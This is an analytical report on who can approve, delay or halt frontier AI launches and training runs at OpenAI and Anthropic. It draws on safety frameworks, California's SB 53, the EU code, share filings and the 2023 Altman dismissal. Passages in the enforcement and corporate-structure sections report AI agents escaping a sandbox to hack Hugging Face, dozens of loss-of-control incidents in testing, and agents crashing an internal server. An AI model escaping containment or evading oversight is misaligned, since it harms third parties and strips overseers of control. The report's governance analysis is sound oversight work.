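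A footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2 similarly said the company "might decide to lower" its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.4, the duty to delay itself depends on competitors. Besides its duty to delay when it is clearly ahead, Anthropic must delay as needed if all its leading competitors can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained and it cannot yet do the same. Neither duty applies if it is level with a careless rival. Anthropic argues that pausing alone in that situation could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

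The two companies also check this power differently. OpenAI has to tell the public, so an analyst should look for a public acknowledgement. Anthropic has to persuade its board and the trust, and the trust's approval might never become visible outside the company.

### System cards and the word "we"

The companies' commitments give little reason to expect a system card to say who decided on a launch. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its reasoning for the decision to deploy, and any other context that was decisive, but not to name the decider or report what the advisory group recommended. Anthropic goes a little further by committing to discuss in its Risk Reports "how these decisions were made" for certain models it used internally between reports.

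OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced conclusions about test results without saying who reached them. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that its evidence had "led us to conclude last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Anthropic, announcing in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, called this "our determination". It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Knowing who decided matters most when the decision depends on subjective judgement.

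An analyst can partly fill the gap by checking which rule was in force on the day of the announcement. On 10 February that was still version 2.2, which gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on thresholds. If Anthropic followed its policy, those two people decided. The map should record this as a medium-confidence inference from the rule, not as an observed event. For OpenAI, the same method points to the Safety Advisory Group, but with less confidence, because leadership can act without it.

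Searching a card for the names of the deciding bodies and for "recommended", "approved" and "determined", then checking the subject of each verb, can help show who decided what. A sentence reporting that the advisory group opposed a launch and the chief executive went ahead would be more useful than the rest of the card. It also helps to check whether the card is an addendum. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 as an addendum to the one for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's framework covers a deployment only if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses, so some addenda may describe launches that never needed a new recommendation.

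### The missing veto

Critics argue that frameworks like these leave the company free to do what it wants. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged version 2 better than its predecessor but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that safeguards work. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and said the change broke promises people had relied on. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development separately from arrangements for accountability. A developer can therefore set conditions for halting without making anyone responsible for applying them, as OpenAI does at the Critical level.

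Nobody below the board can stop OpenAI's chief executive from launching a model, so the complaint that there is no veto is correct about launches there. It is only partly correct about Anthropic, where the officer probably has a veto on paper and the trust has one in a single scenario.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the decision with one person. Everyone knows whom to blame, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named owner, and one person can act quickly in an emergency. Giving several people a veto also leads to more mistaken stops. If five reviewers each hold a veto, each wrongly objects to a safe model one time in 20, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will block a safe model about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 5% for a single decider.

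By the same arithmetic, vetoes work better when the model is dangerous. If each reviewer has an even chance of noticing the danger, a single decider misses it half the time, while five veto holders all miss it only about 3% of the time. Reviewers who read the same report will tend to make the same mistakes, which narrows the gap in both cases. The choice then depends mostly on which error does more harm. A single decider looks better for a routine update, but the argument for a veto is much stronger for a model at the Critical level, or one whose weights the company is about to publish, because a wrong launch may be impossible to undo.

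A company can also let one person approve a launch and many people halt a run. OpenAI's 30-minute alerts work roughly like this. However, OpenAI did not say in August who can order a paused run to resume, and whoever can do that can overrule the people who stopped it.

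## Using the governance disclosures that California and the EU require

OpenAI and Anthropic largely chose what to put in the frameworks coded so far. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish certain facts about how they manage risk, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise to tell regulators much more. These rules give an analyst some new entries for the map. They also make it riskier for a company to misdescribe itself, so what it publishes earns a higher grade.

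### California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act

The act, usually called SB 53, applies in full to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature lists ten topics that such a company must cover in a published framework. Three of them bear on who decides:

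- how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to launch a model or use it extensively in-house;
- what internal governance practices it has for making sure that staff follow the framework;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, which it can do without naming an office or saying whether its reviewers can block anything. The ten topics don't include decisions to start or continue a training run, so whatever a company publishes about those decisions is mostly voluntary.

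The company must also by law comply with its own framework, so it would be breaking the law if the framework gave a safety committee a veto and the chief executive ignored it. However, California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group, so the fine alone is unlikely to stop a launch. The duty to comply probably also gives company lawyers a reason to keep vetoes out of the framework.

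A developer must publish a transparency report when it launches a new or substantially modified model, and a system card can serve as one. Large developers have to summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, but they don't have to disclose who approved the launch.

Some of the act's smaller provisions affect how an analyst should grade these documents. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the published version can legally be up to a month out of date. A company that redacts a passage must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. A redaction notice in a passage on governance therefore shows that the company has withheld some written detail, although a company can avoid the notice by never writing the detail down. The act also bans materially false or misleading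 statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so optimistic descriptions are better protected than invented ones.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the means to check them. Much of the checking happens out of public view. Large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the public has no right to see them. Independent audits might have tested whether a committee's powers work in practice, but according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 to address opposition to the bill.

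### The EU's code of practice

The EU code is voluntary. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to five to 15 companies.

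The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to assigning four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Commission presumes that a company has done this properly if it follows a model arrangement. In that arrangement, a board committee oversees the whole process. Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, who runs neither, monitors those risks and carries out risk assessments. An internal auditor or someone similar assures the board that the process is adequate.

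This separates the people who take risks from the people who check them, but it doesn't give the checkers a veto. The closest thing to a veto is the company's promise to proceed with a model's development, launch or use only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. That promise covers training as well as launches, but the company chooses who decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Regulators see much more than the public does.

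| Document | What the EU's AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The unredacted text, within five business days of its approval | A summary where needed, without sensitive commercial details |
| Model Report | The text by launch, redacted only where national security law requires it | A summary of results and safeguards where needed |
| Records of key decisions | On request | Nothing |

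The Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision, which is very close to what an authority map needs. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it immediately sends an interim version that includes this description. The public summary need not include it. An analyst should therefore mark some blanks on the map as "regulator may know" instead of "unknown", because a later investigation or leak could fill them. However, the description could contain only generalities.

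### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published one document for both the California and EU rules on 28 May 2026. It is the framework that California requires, but for the EU it is a "publicly available summary" of a fuller document, so something missing from it may still be in the text that the AI Office holds.

| What OpenAI wrote | What to enter on the map | What remains blank |
|---|---|---|
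| The framework covers models launched externally and "in some cases" used internally | A narrow trigger for internal use | Which cases |
| "We" weigh the remaining risk | Decide, holder unknown | Who "we" are |
| A model above the acceptable risk level "is not deployed" without further safeguards | A rule against launch, holder unknown | Who judges the level |
| A model within that level "may be approved for continued development and internal use" | Decide, holder unknown | Who approves, and whether a run stops without approval |
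| The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the written justification, "as available and appropriate" | Recommend | Whether a launch can go ahead without them |
| Response teams act to "mitigate and contain incidents" | Possible halt | Who is on the teams, and whether they can stop a run |
| OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California act | A legal duty, no power | Which person answers for it |
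| The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited exercises oversight "for EU purposes" | Receive information | Whether it can refuse a launch |
| Seven listed officers and groups may propose changes | Recommend | Who approves the final text |
| The legal department determines which updates the framework needs | Decide, on that question only | Whether leadership can overrule it |
| Two boards see material changes "for oversight" | Receive information | Whether either can reject them |

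OpenAI's wording on continued development implies that somebody approves carrying on with a training run, although the older Preparedness Framework gives nobody the stated task of approving the start of one. The wording may describe a real checkpoint, or it may just echo the EU code, which lists "development" alongside launch and use. The entry deserves low confidence until another source describes such an approval.

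The main new actor is the board of OpenAI Ireland. The company is the legal provider of OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU, so its directors might be able to keep a model off the European market, but they would have no obvious way to stop a training run or a launch elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't explain what the directors see before a launch or who appoints them. If the parent company appoints them, as is usual for a subsidiary, it could replace directors who objected. The map should list a veto over European launches as "unknown", separate from the well-sourced entry for oversight.

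For launch decisions, OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of its older framework, under which the chief executive decides. This leaves the appendix's legal status unclear. OpenAI must comply with the framework it publishes for California, but it describes the older one as including practices that go beyond the law, so it could argue that breaching Appendix B isn't a violation. The Attorney General could reply that the appendix is binding because OpenAI relies on it to describe its governance. Even if OpenAI won that argument, a materially false account of the appendix could still violate the ban on misleading statements.

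OpenAI is unusually specific about who may propose changes, naming the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. It presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish board. This is a weaker requirement than Anthropic's, which is to ask its board for approval. The analyst should also check that each post is still filled, especially head of Preparedness, because OpenAI may have disbanded that team.

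Readers can use the EU code's four responsibilities to compare the two companies, although Anthropic didn't write its Responsible Scaling Policy as a filing under the code.

| Responsibility | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Irish board | Company board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Ownership | Nobody identified | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
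| Support and monitoring | Legal and compliance reviews, nobody identified | Staff who draft the Risk Report and collect criticism |
| Assurance | Outside experts, whom OpenAI "may" consult | Outside reviewers, if the trust asks for them |

Anthropic's policy is more informative than OpenAI's, mostly because it identifies who makes the decision. OpenAI may have included the missing details in the version it sent to the EU, so the table compares only what the companies have told the public and can't show which has better controls.

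### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. A watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It said that internal experts, "including from our Safety Advisory Group", had confirmed that this model could not do this.

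That remark is useful evidence for the map because OpenAI rarely reveals what the group concluded about a particular model. It fits the earlier reading that the group rules on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. But the word "including" means other experts may also have been involved, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to mention the group, since it was defending itself against a legal accusation. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the lack of a visible case is weak evidence that there is no investigation.

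In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report this to the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Developers mainly have to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but not in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

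On 16 November the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the incident under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the practices. OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, the public record held at most about a third of them. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major lab has identified.

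The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, not OpenAI OpCo LLC. The suit doesn't appear to rest on SB 53, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's allocation of responsibility, but it shows that the company's choice of compliance entity doesn't limit whom the state can pursue. No one seems to have been fined under SB 53 so far.

### Duties to describe and powers to stop

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, in December 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the act with California and Illinois laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An analyst can expect the act to produce more documents, but should check when each duty takes effect before treating a missing document as a violation.

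Federal law could remove some of these duties, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In November 2026, Ziosi still described California as implementing the act while the federal government was dealing with similar questions. If Congress overrode the state laws, the published frameworks would still be evidence of what companies had promised, but a false statement in them would carry less legal risk.

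Few existing rules give anyone the power to stop an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and finds binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None of them fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume. Perez adds that American state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a system.

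Perez focused mainly on systems already in operation, so the count isn't a direct measure of who can block a launch or a training run. It also gives a minor guideline the same weight as a statute. But SB 53 and the EU code fit the pattern, since both make companies describe their decisions and let them choose who decides. An analyst who finds that a company complies with SB 53 knows that it published a description, but has no reason yet to be more confident about any veto.

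Some outsiders hold powers that belong on the map. A California court could order changes at OpenAI if the state wins its case, and the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality. The department's row can be marked high confidence for that event. It is less certain that the department could do the same again, because the directive is unpublished and its exact legal basis is unstated.

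## Tracing ultimate control through charters, trusts, state agreements and share filings

OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on a launch, and Anthropic's chief executive shares it with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither company's safety framework covers who can replace the chief executive. An analyst has to look for that in charters, trust agreements, share prospectuses and agreements with state governments.

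1. Find the certificate of incorporation, or charter, that was in force on the date of the decision. Companies often amend theirs around big transactions, as Anthropic did in September 2026 while preparing to go public.
2. List the share classes, with the votes each one has and the matters it votes on. A share with no financial value can have most of the power.
3. Go through the board seat by seat. Note who elects and removes each director, and what happens if the vote is tied or a seat is empty.
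4. Find out who can amend each document, including contracts outside the charter.
5. Note which rights lapse, and what ends them.

The analyst then asks who can replace the people who elect the directors, and continues upwards until there is nobody left to ask about.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and had to publish far more about who controls it than before. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of shares. The table also draws on *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which examines the contracts attached to the prospectus.

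| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What ends the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | Nothing stated |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | Going to work for a rival |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including directors the trust doesn't elect | Fewer than three founders left in that company for 90 days |
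| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Usually becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No end date, but amendment is possible |

The founders' 50.1% and the trust's board majority apply to different votes, and Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding them together. The founders win general shareholder votes, the trust picks most of the board, and between them they elect every director.

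### What 50.1% can do

If every Class A holder voted for a resolution and the founders' company voted against it, the resolution would fail by 49.9% to 50.1%. Selling more Class A shares wouldn't change this, because the F share's percentage of the vote is fixed. The founders also don't need to own much of the company to keep this control. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but that doesn't affect the F share.

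A majority of the remaining founders decides how the F share votes, so four of the seven are enough. If no majority forms, the F share's votes generally split in the same proportions as Class A's. For example, if Class A holders favour a resolution by 60 to 40, the F share's 50.1 points also split 60 to 40, and the total result is the same. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the Class A holders, who include the founders themselves.

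Control also becomes more concentrated as founders leave. Once only three remain, two of them can direct 50.1% of the votes. A fifth departure starts the 90-day period.

The press reported the founders' majority before it appeared in a public filing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* attributed it to people familiar with the planning. The prospectus later confirmed the report, which is a good reason to grade that outlet higher on Anthropic's corporate plans, though not on Anthropic's safety decisions.

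### Who can replace Anthropic's chief executive

Under Delaware law, a company's board appoints and dismisses its chief executive, so board seats matter more here than the general vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's close reading of the charter as it stood in early October, counts seven seats. Common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four. Under the prospectus, the founders' company receives its F share just before the public sale is completed, and from then on it can elect the directors the trust doesn't. On a board of seven, that would give the founders three seats, including the one that outside investors filled under the earlier charter.

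Anthropic's lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trust would begin with one of the board's five directors and rise to three. Anthropic announced that the trust had reached a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026.

The trust's majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of its appointees, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive breaks ties, unless he has a conflict of interest or isn't a director. If the six had split evenly over whether to continue a dangerous training run, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have cast the deciding vote, even though he was one of the two people whose decision the board was supposed to check. A motion to dismiss him would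 have failed on a 3–3 vote even without his casting vote.

The trust could presumably have fixed this by filling the seat. The five-month delay may reflect a careful search or a lack of urgency, and the public evidence doesn't favour either explanation. In the prospectus, Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" directors, a count that includes empty seats, so an analyst should check how many directors are actually serving as well as how many seats exist.

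### Who can change the trust

The power of the trust's one share depends on the rules protecting it. Under an earlier charter, discussed in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing the trust's rights required a special shareholder vote and the support of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so any two directors could block a change. By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the separate trust agreement, which was then secret. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that, according to one paper, a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

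The threshold reported before the filing was 85% of the shareholder vote, which would let anyone with more than 15% block a change. The co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. Lichtenberg gives 846.8 million shares as about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares overall, so the founders own about 10%. Their share of the votes is larger because Class N doesn't vote, but it would exceed 15% only if Class N made up more than about a third of the company. The founders may therefore have needed a few allies to block a change, whether to protect the trust or themselves.

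Under the new share structure, it matters more which shares count towards an 85% threshold. If the F share counted, the founders' company could block any amendment alone, but to pass one it would need 34.9 of Class A's 49.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. If only Class A counted, the F share would not help the founders block or pass an amendment. They would also lose blocking power as they gave their shares away, since keeping 20% of their present holding would leave them with about 2% of the company. They might keep some of the votes on the donated shares, because the exhibits include irrevocable proxies that give Dario Amodei the votes of two charities' shares.

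The founders and employees together may now be able to overrule the trust. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus this way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Collecting their votes would be much easier than collecting 85% of all votes. That power would also help explain why employees have a class of shares that votes only on limited matters.

If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors could not change the trust, but the founders and staff could if they acted together. They could do so, for example, after the trust's directors dismissed a chief executive whom the staff supported. Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, so the entry on the map should cite the relevant clauses directly and give the percentage and the classes that vote. An entry based only on the 85% report or on Mowshowitz's summary should get medium confidence at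 best.

### Whether the trust is weak

Outsiders questioned Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust long before they could read its terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from May 2024, raised the concern that the trust agreement might unintentionally leave the trustees with no real power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque four days before the prospectus appeared. It also said the trust could block important decisions, under terms that had not been disclosed.

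Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the company's board, and it has used the right to elect. But Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. They could still judge a safety dispute well, but they would probably depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

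The charter that loops read required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This gave the trust an enforceable right to information early enough to act, though it covered transfers and not ordinary launches. According to Anthropic, the trust also advises the board and the company's leadership, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* closes with a commentary from the trust. This shows contact between the trust and the company, but it is weak evidence that the trust changes decisions, because a company would publish much the same things if it only kept the trust informed. The trust's regular briefings and its narrow right of approval over some risk reports are slight evidence of real influence.

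The appointments also don't show that the trust is independent, because management could easily have welcomed every director it elected. Appointing someone management opposed, or removing a director, would be much stronger evidence. Until the trust does one of these, the map should show its power to appoint directors as well documented, its right to some information as fairly well documented, and its effective authority over any particular model as unknown.

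### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

Two boards sit above OpenAI's chief executive. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through special shares called Class N. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they are non-voting.

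The terms come from California and Delaware, whose attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's recapitalisation and agreed not to object to it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed contract. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is a press release summarising the commitments behind Delaware's separate statement.

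The California agreement gives the Foundation's board the "sole" power to appoint the corporation's directors and also the power to remove them. Because "sole" applies only to appointing, other shareholders might have some right of removal too. Another clause exempts certain Class B shares from a rule about new shares that vote on directors, which also suggests that other shareholders have some say. The map should leave this open until somebody checks the corporation's charter.

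The Foundation must also approve several changes in writing. They include:

- changing the corporation's mission or its governance guidelines;
- selling the company or its main assets;
- creating most kinds of new shares that vote on directors;
- changing the charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Foundation's rights.

OpenAI couldn't copy Anthropic's F share without that approval. The Foundation keeps its powers as long as it holds its Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give up those shares. Because the Foundation is a nonprofit, it has no shareholders who could vote that board out.

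The weak point in the Foundation's control is that its board and the corporation's have almost the same members. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, found in September that only Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's. OpenAI had promised at least one more such director within a year of the deal, but hadn't named one after ten months. Directors on both boards would be deciding whether to replace themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, calling the Foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

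The OpenAI Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its own share rights. The state can't veto these changes, but it can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the plan, and either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. Neither side can end the agreement alone. An expert whom Fortune interviewed in June wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify any terms that got in the way of a share sale at a good price.

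### The committee's power over releases

The California agreement also settles much of the doubt about whether the Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch. OpenAI said in February 2025 that the committee could delay one, then left that power out of its April framework. In October it agreed in writing that the committee "has and will continue to have" authority to require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. "Has" implies that the committee already held this power, so the appendix to the April framework was probably incomplete. The entry for a formal veto over launches can change from unknown to high confidence from October 2025, and to medium confidence for the six months before.

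The February statement, the California agreement and the Delaware release all trace back to OpenAI, so they don't independently confirm one another. California says expressly that it relied on what the company told it. Still, a false statement in the agreement would have more serious consequences for OpenAI than the embarrassment a loose sentence in a blog post might cause, because it would undermine the state's promise not to object.

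Testimony about how the committee has used its power is better evidence still. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's evidence in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested" a delay, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. A request is weaker than an order, and the committee's veto remains untested against resistance. But Weissman's complaint that there was no evidence of control is now out of date, at least for launches.

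It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. It oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", and OpenAI promised it an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. If resuming a risky training run is such an action, the committee could stop it. OpenAI hasn't publicly defined "effective approval right", and the contract that creates the right is unpublished. California was due to receive a copy, so this is another blank to mark "regulator may know".

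The committee's veto also depends on the Foundation's board, which granted the committee its powers and could presumably narrow them. OpenAI would have to give the California Attorney General advance notice of a material change, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period. If nearly every director wanted a launch that the committee opposed, the committee's best protection might be the legal rule that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety decisions. The prospectus's summary of Anthropic directors' duties includes no equivalent rule and instead describes balancing shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects and the company's public purpose.

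A prospectus from OpenAI would help fill the remaining gaps. In September, Not For Private Gain cited reports that the company planned to list in 2027 or sooner. The first things to check would be whether the Foundation's Class N rights survive the listing unchanged, whether other shareholders can remove directors, and whether the committee's contract is among the exhibits. Companies can black out some terms in exhibits, and Anthropic heavily redacted its commercial contracts, removing details such as prices and revenue targets.

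### From rare powers to everyday decisions

Put together, the documents give these answers to the question of who can replace the people who decide.

| Person or body | Who can replace it | Confidence in the formal right |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive | Its board, where the trust elects the majority | High |
| Anthropic's trust-elected directors | The trust | High |
| Anthropic's trustees | The trustees elect their successors, and an amendment could change the rules | Medium until someone checks the trust agreement |
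| OpenAI's chief executive | The corporation's board | High |
| OpenAI's corporate directors | The Foundation's board, and possibly other shareholders | High for the Foundation, unknown for others |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Medium, inferred from the committee's place under that board |

Charters, trust documents, state agreements and share filings are strong evidence of a developer's rules, and they are easy to check because anyone can compare one version of a charter with the next. But the powers they cover are rarely used, and most decisions about training are made by people far below those who hold these powers.

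Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show the gap between formal control and operational decisions. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June staff responding to suspicious activity by AI agents linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The Foundation's right to appoint every director had no visible effect on the decision to resume, and it isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about the problem. If it hadn't, its authority over that decision was purely formal.

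The power to replace someone can influence their decisions even if no one uses it. A chief executive who expects the board to object may cancel a risky run before the directors hear of it, and outsiders would see nothing. A quiet board may therefore still have power. But the board may not be the reason for every cautious decision, so an analyst needs some sign of its influence, such as a director's testimony or a change of plan just before a meeting.

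Board changes are easier to follow at companies that sell shares to the public in the United States. These companies must generally report the departure of a director or chief executive, or a charter amendment, to the securities regulator within four business days. OpenAI has no such duty while it remains private, so an analyst has to rely on its announcements, its dealings with the two attorneys general and whatever comes out in court.

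## Separating formal from effective authority: the removal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. By 22 November he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. It is the best-documented case in which formal and effective authority differed at a frontier developer, because most of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit.

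To compare a formal power with what happens in practice, an analyst first writes down what should happen if its holder uses it, then looks for a case where somebody resisted. The analyst notes who complied, for how long, and what those who refused could threaten, then revises only the expectations that the case tested.

### The board's powers on paper

In 2023 a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. The members were chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. According to Piedmont Exedra, the law professor David Schizer testified that choosing, assessing and, if necessary, firing the chief executive is a central duty of such a board. Microsoft had invested $13 billion (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*) but had no vote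 on the board.

The board's power over launches is harder to establish. OpenAI has published an early email in which Altman told Elon Musk, a co-founder, that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. OpenAI may never have adopted that plan. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*). ChatGPT may not have counted as a dangerous technology, so its launch doesn't prove that the rule never existed. But the board could use such a rule to stop a launch only if its directors knew about the launch beforehand.

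The board's ability to use its right to dismiss the chief executive also depended on who the directors were. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it wasn't feasible until several directors had left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Four votes out of six were enough in November 2023, but four directors may not have been willing to vote for removal a year earlier. An entry for this power should therefore list the directors on the date in question.

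### The memo and the dismissal

Sutskever gave that account under oath on 1 October 2025, in a pretrial deposition in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded.

According to Sutskever, the independent directors asked him to collect evidence about Altman, and the request most likely came from D'Angelo. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would otherwise "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

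Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo also relayed stories that Murati had heard from colleagues, and Sutskever didn't check these with the colleagues. When a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

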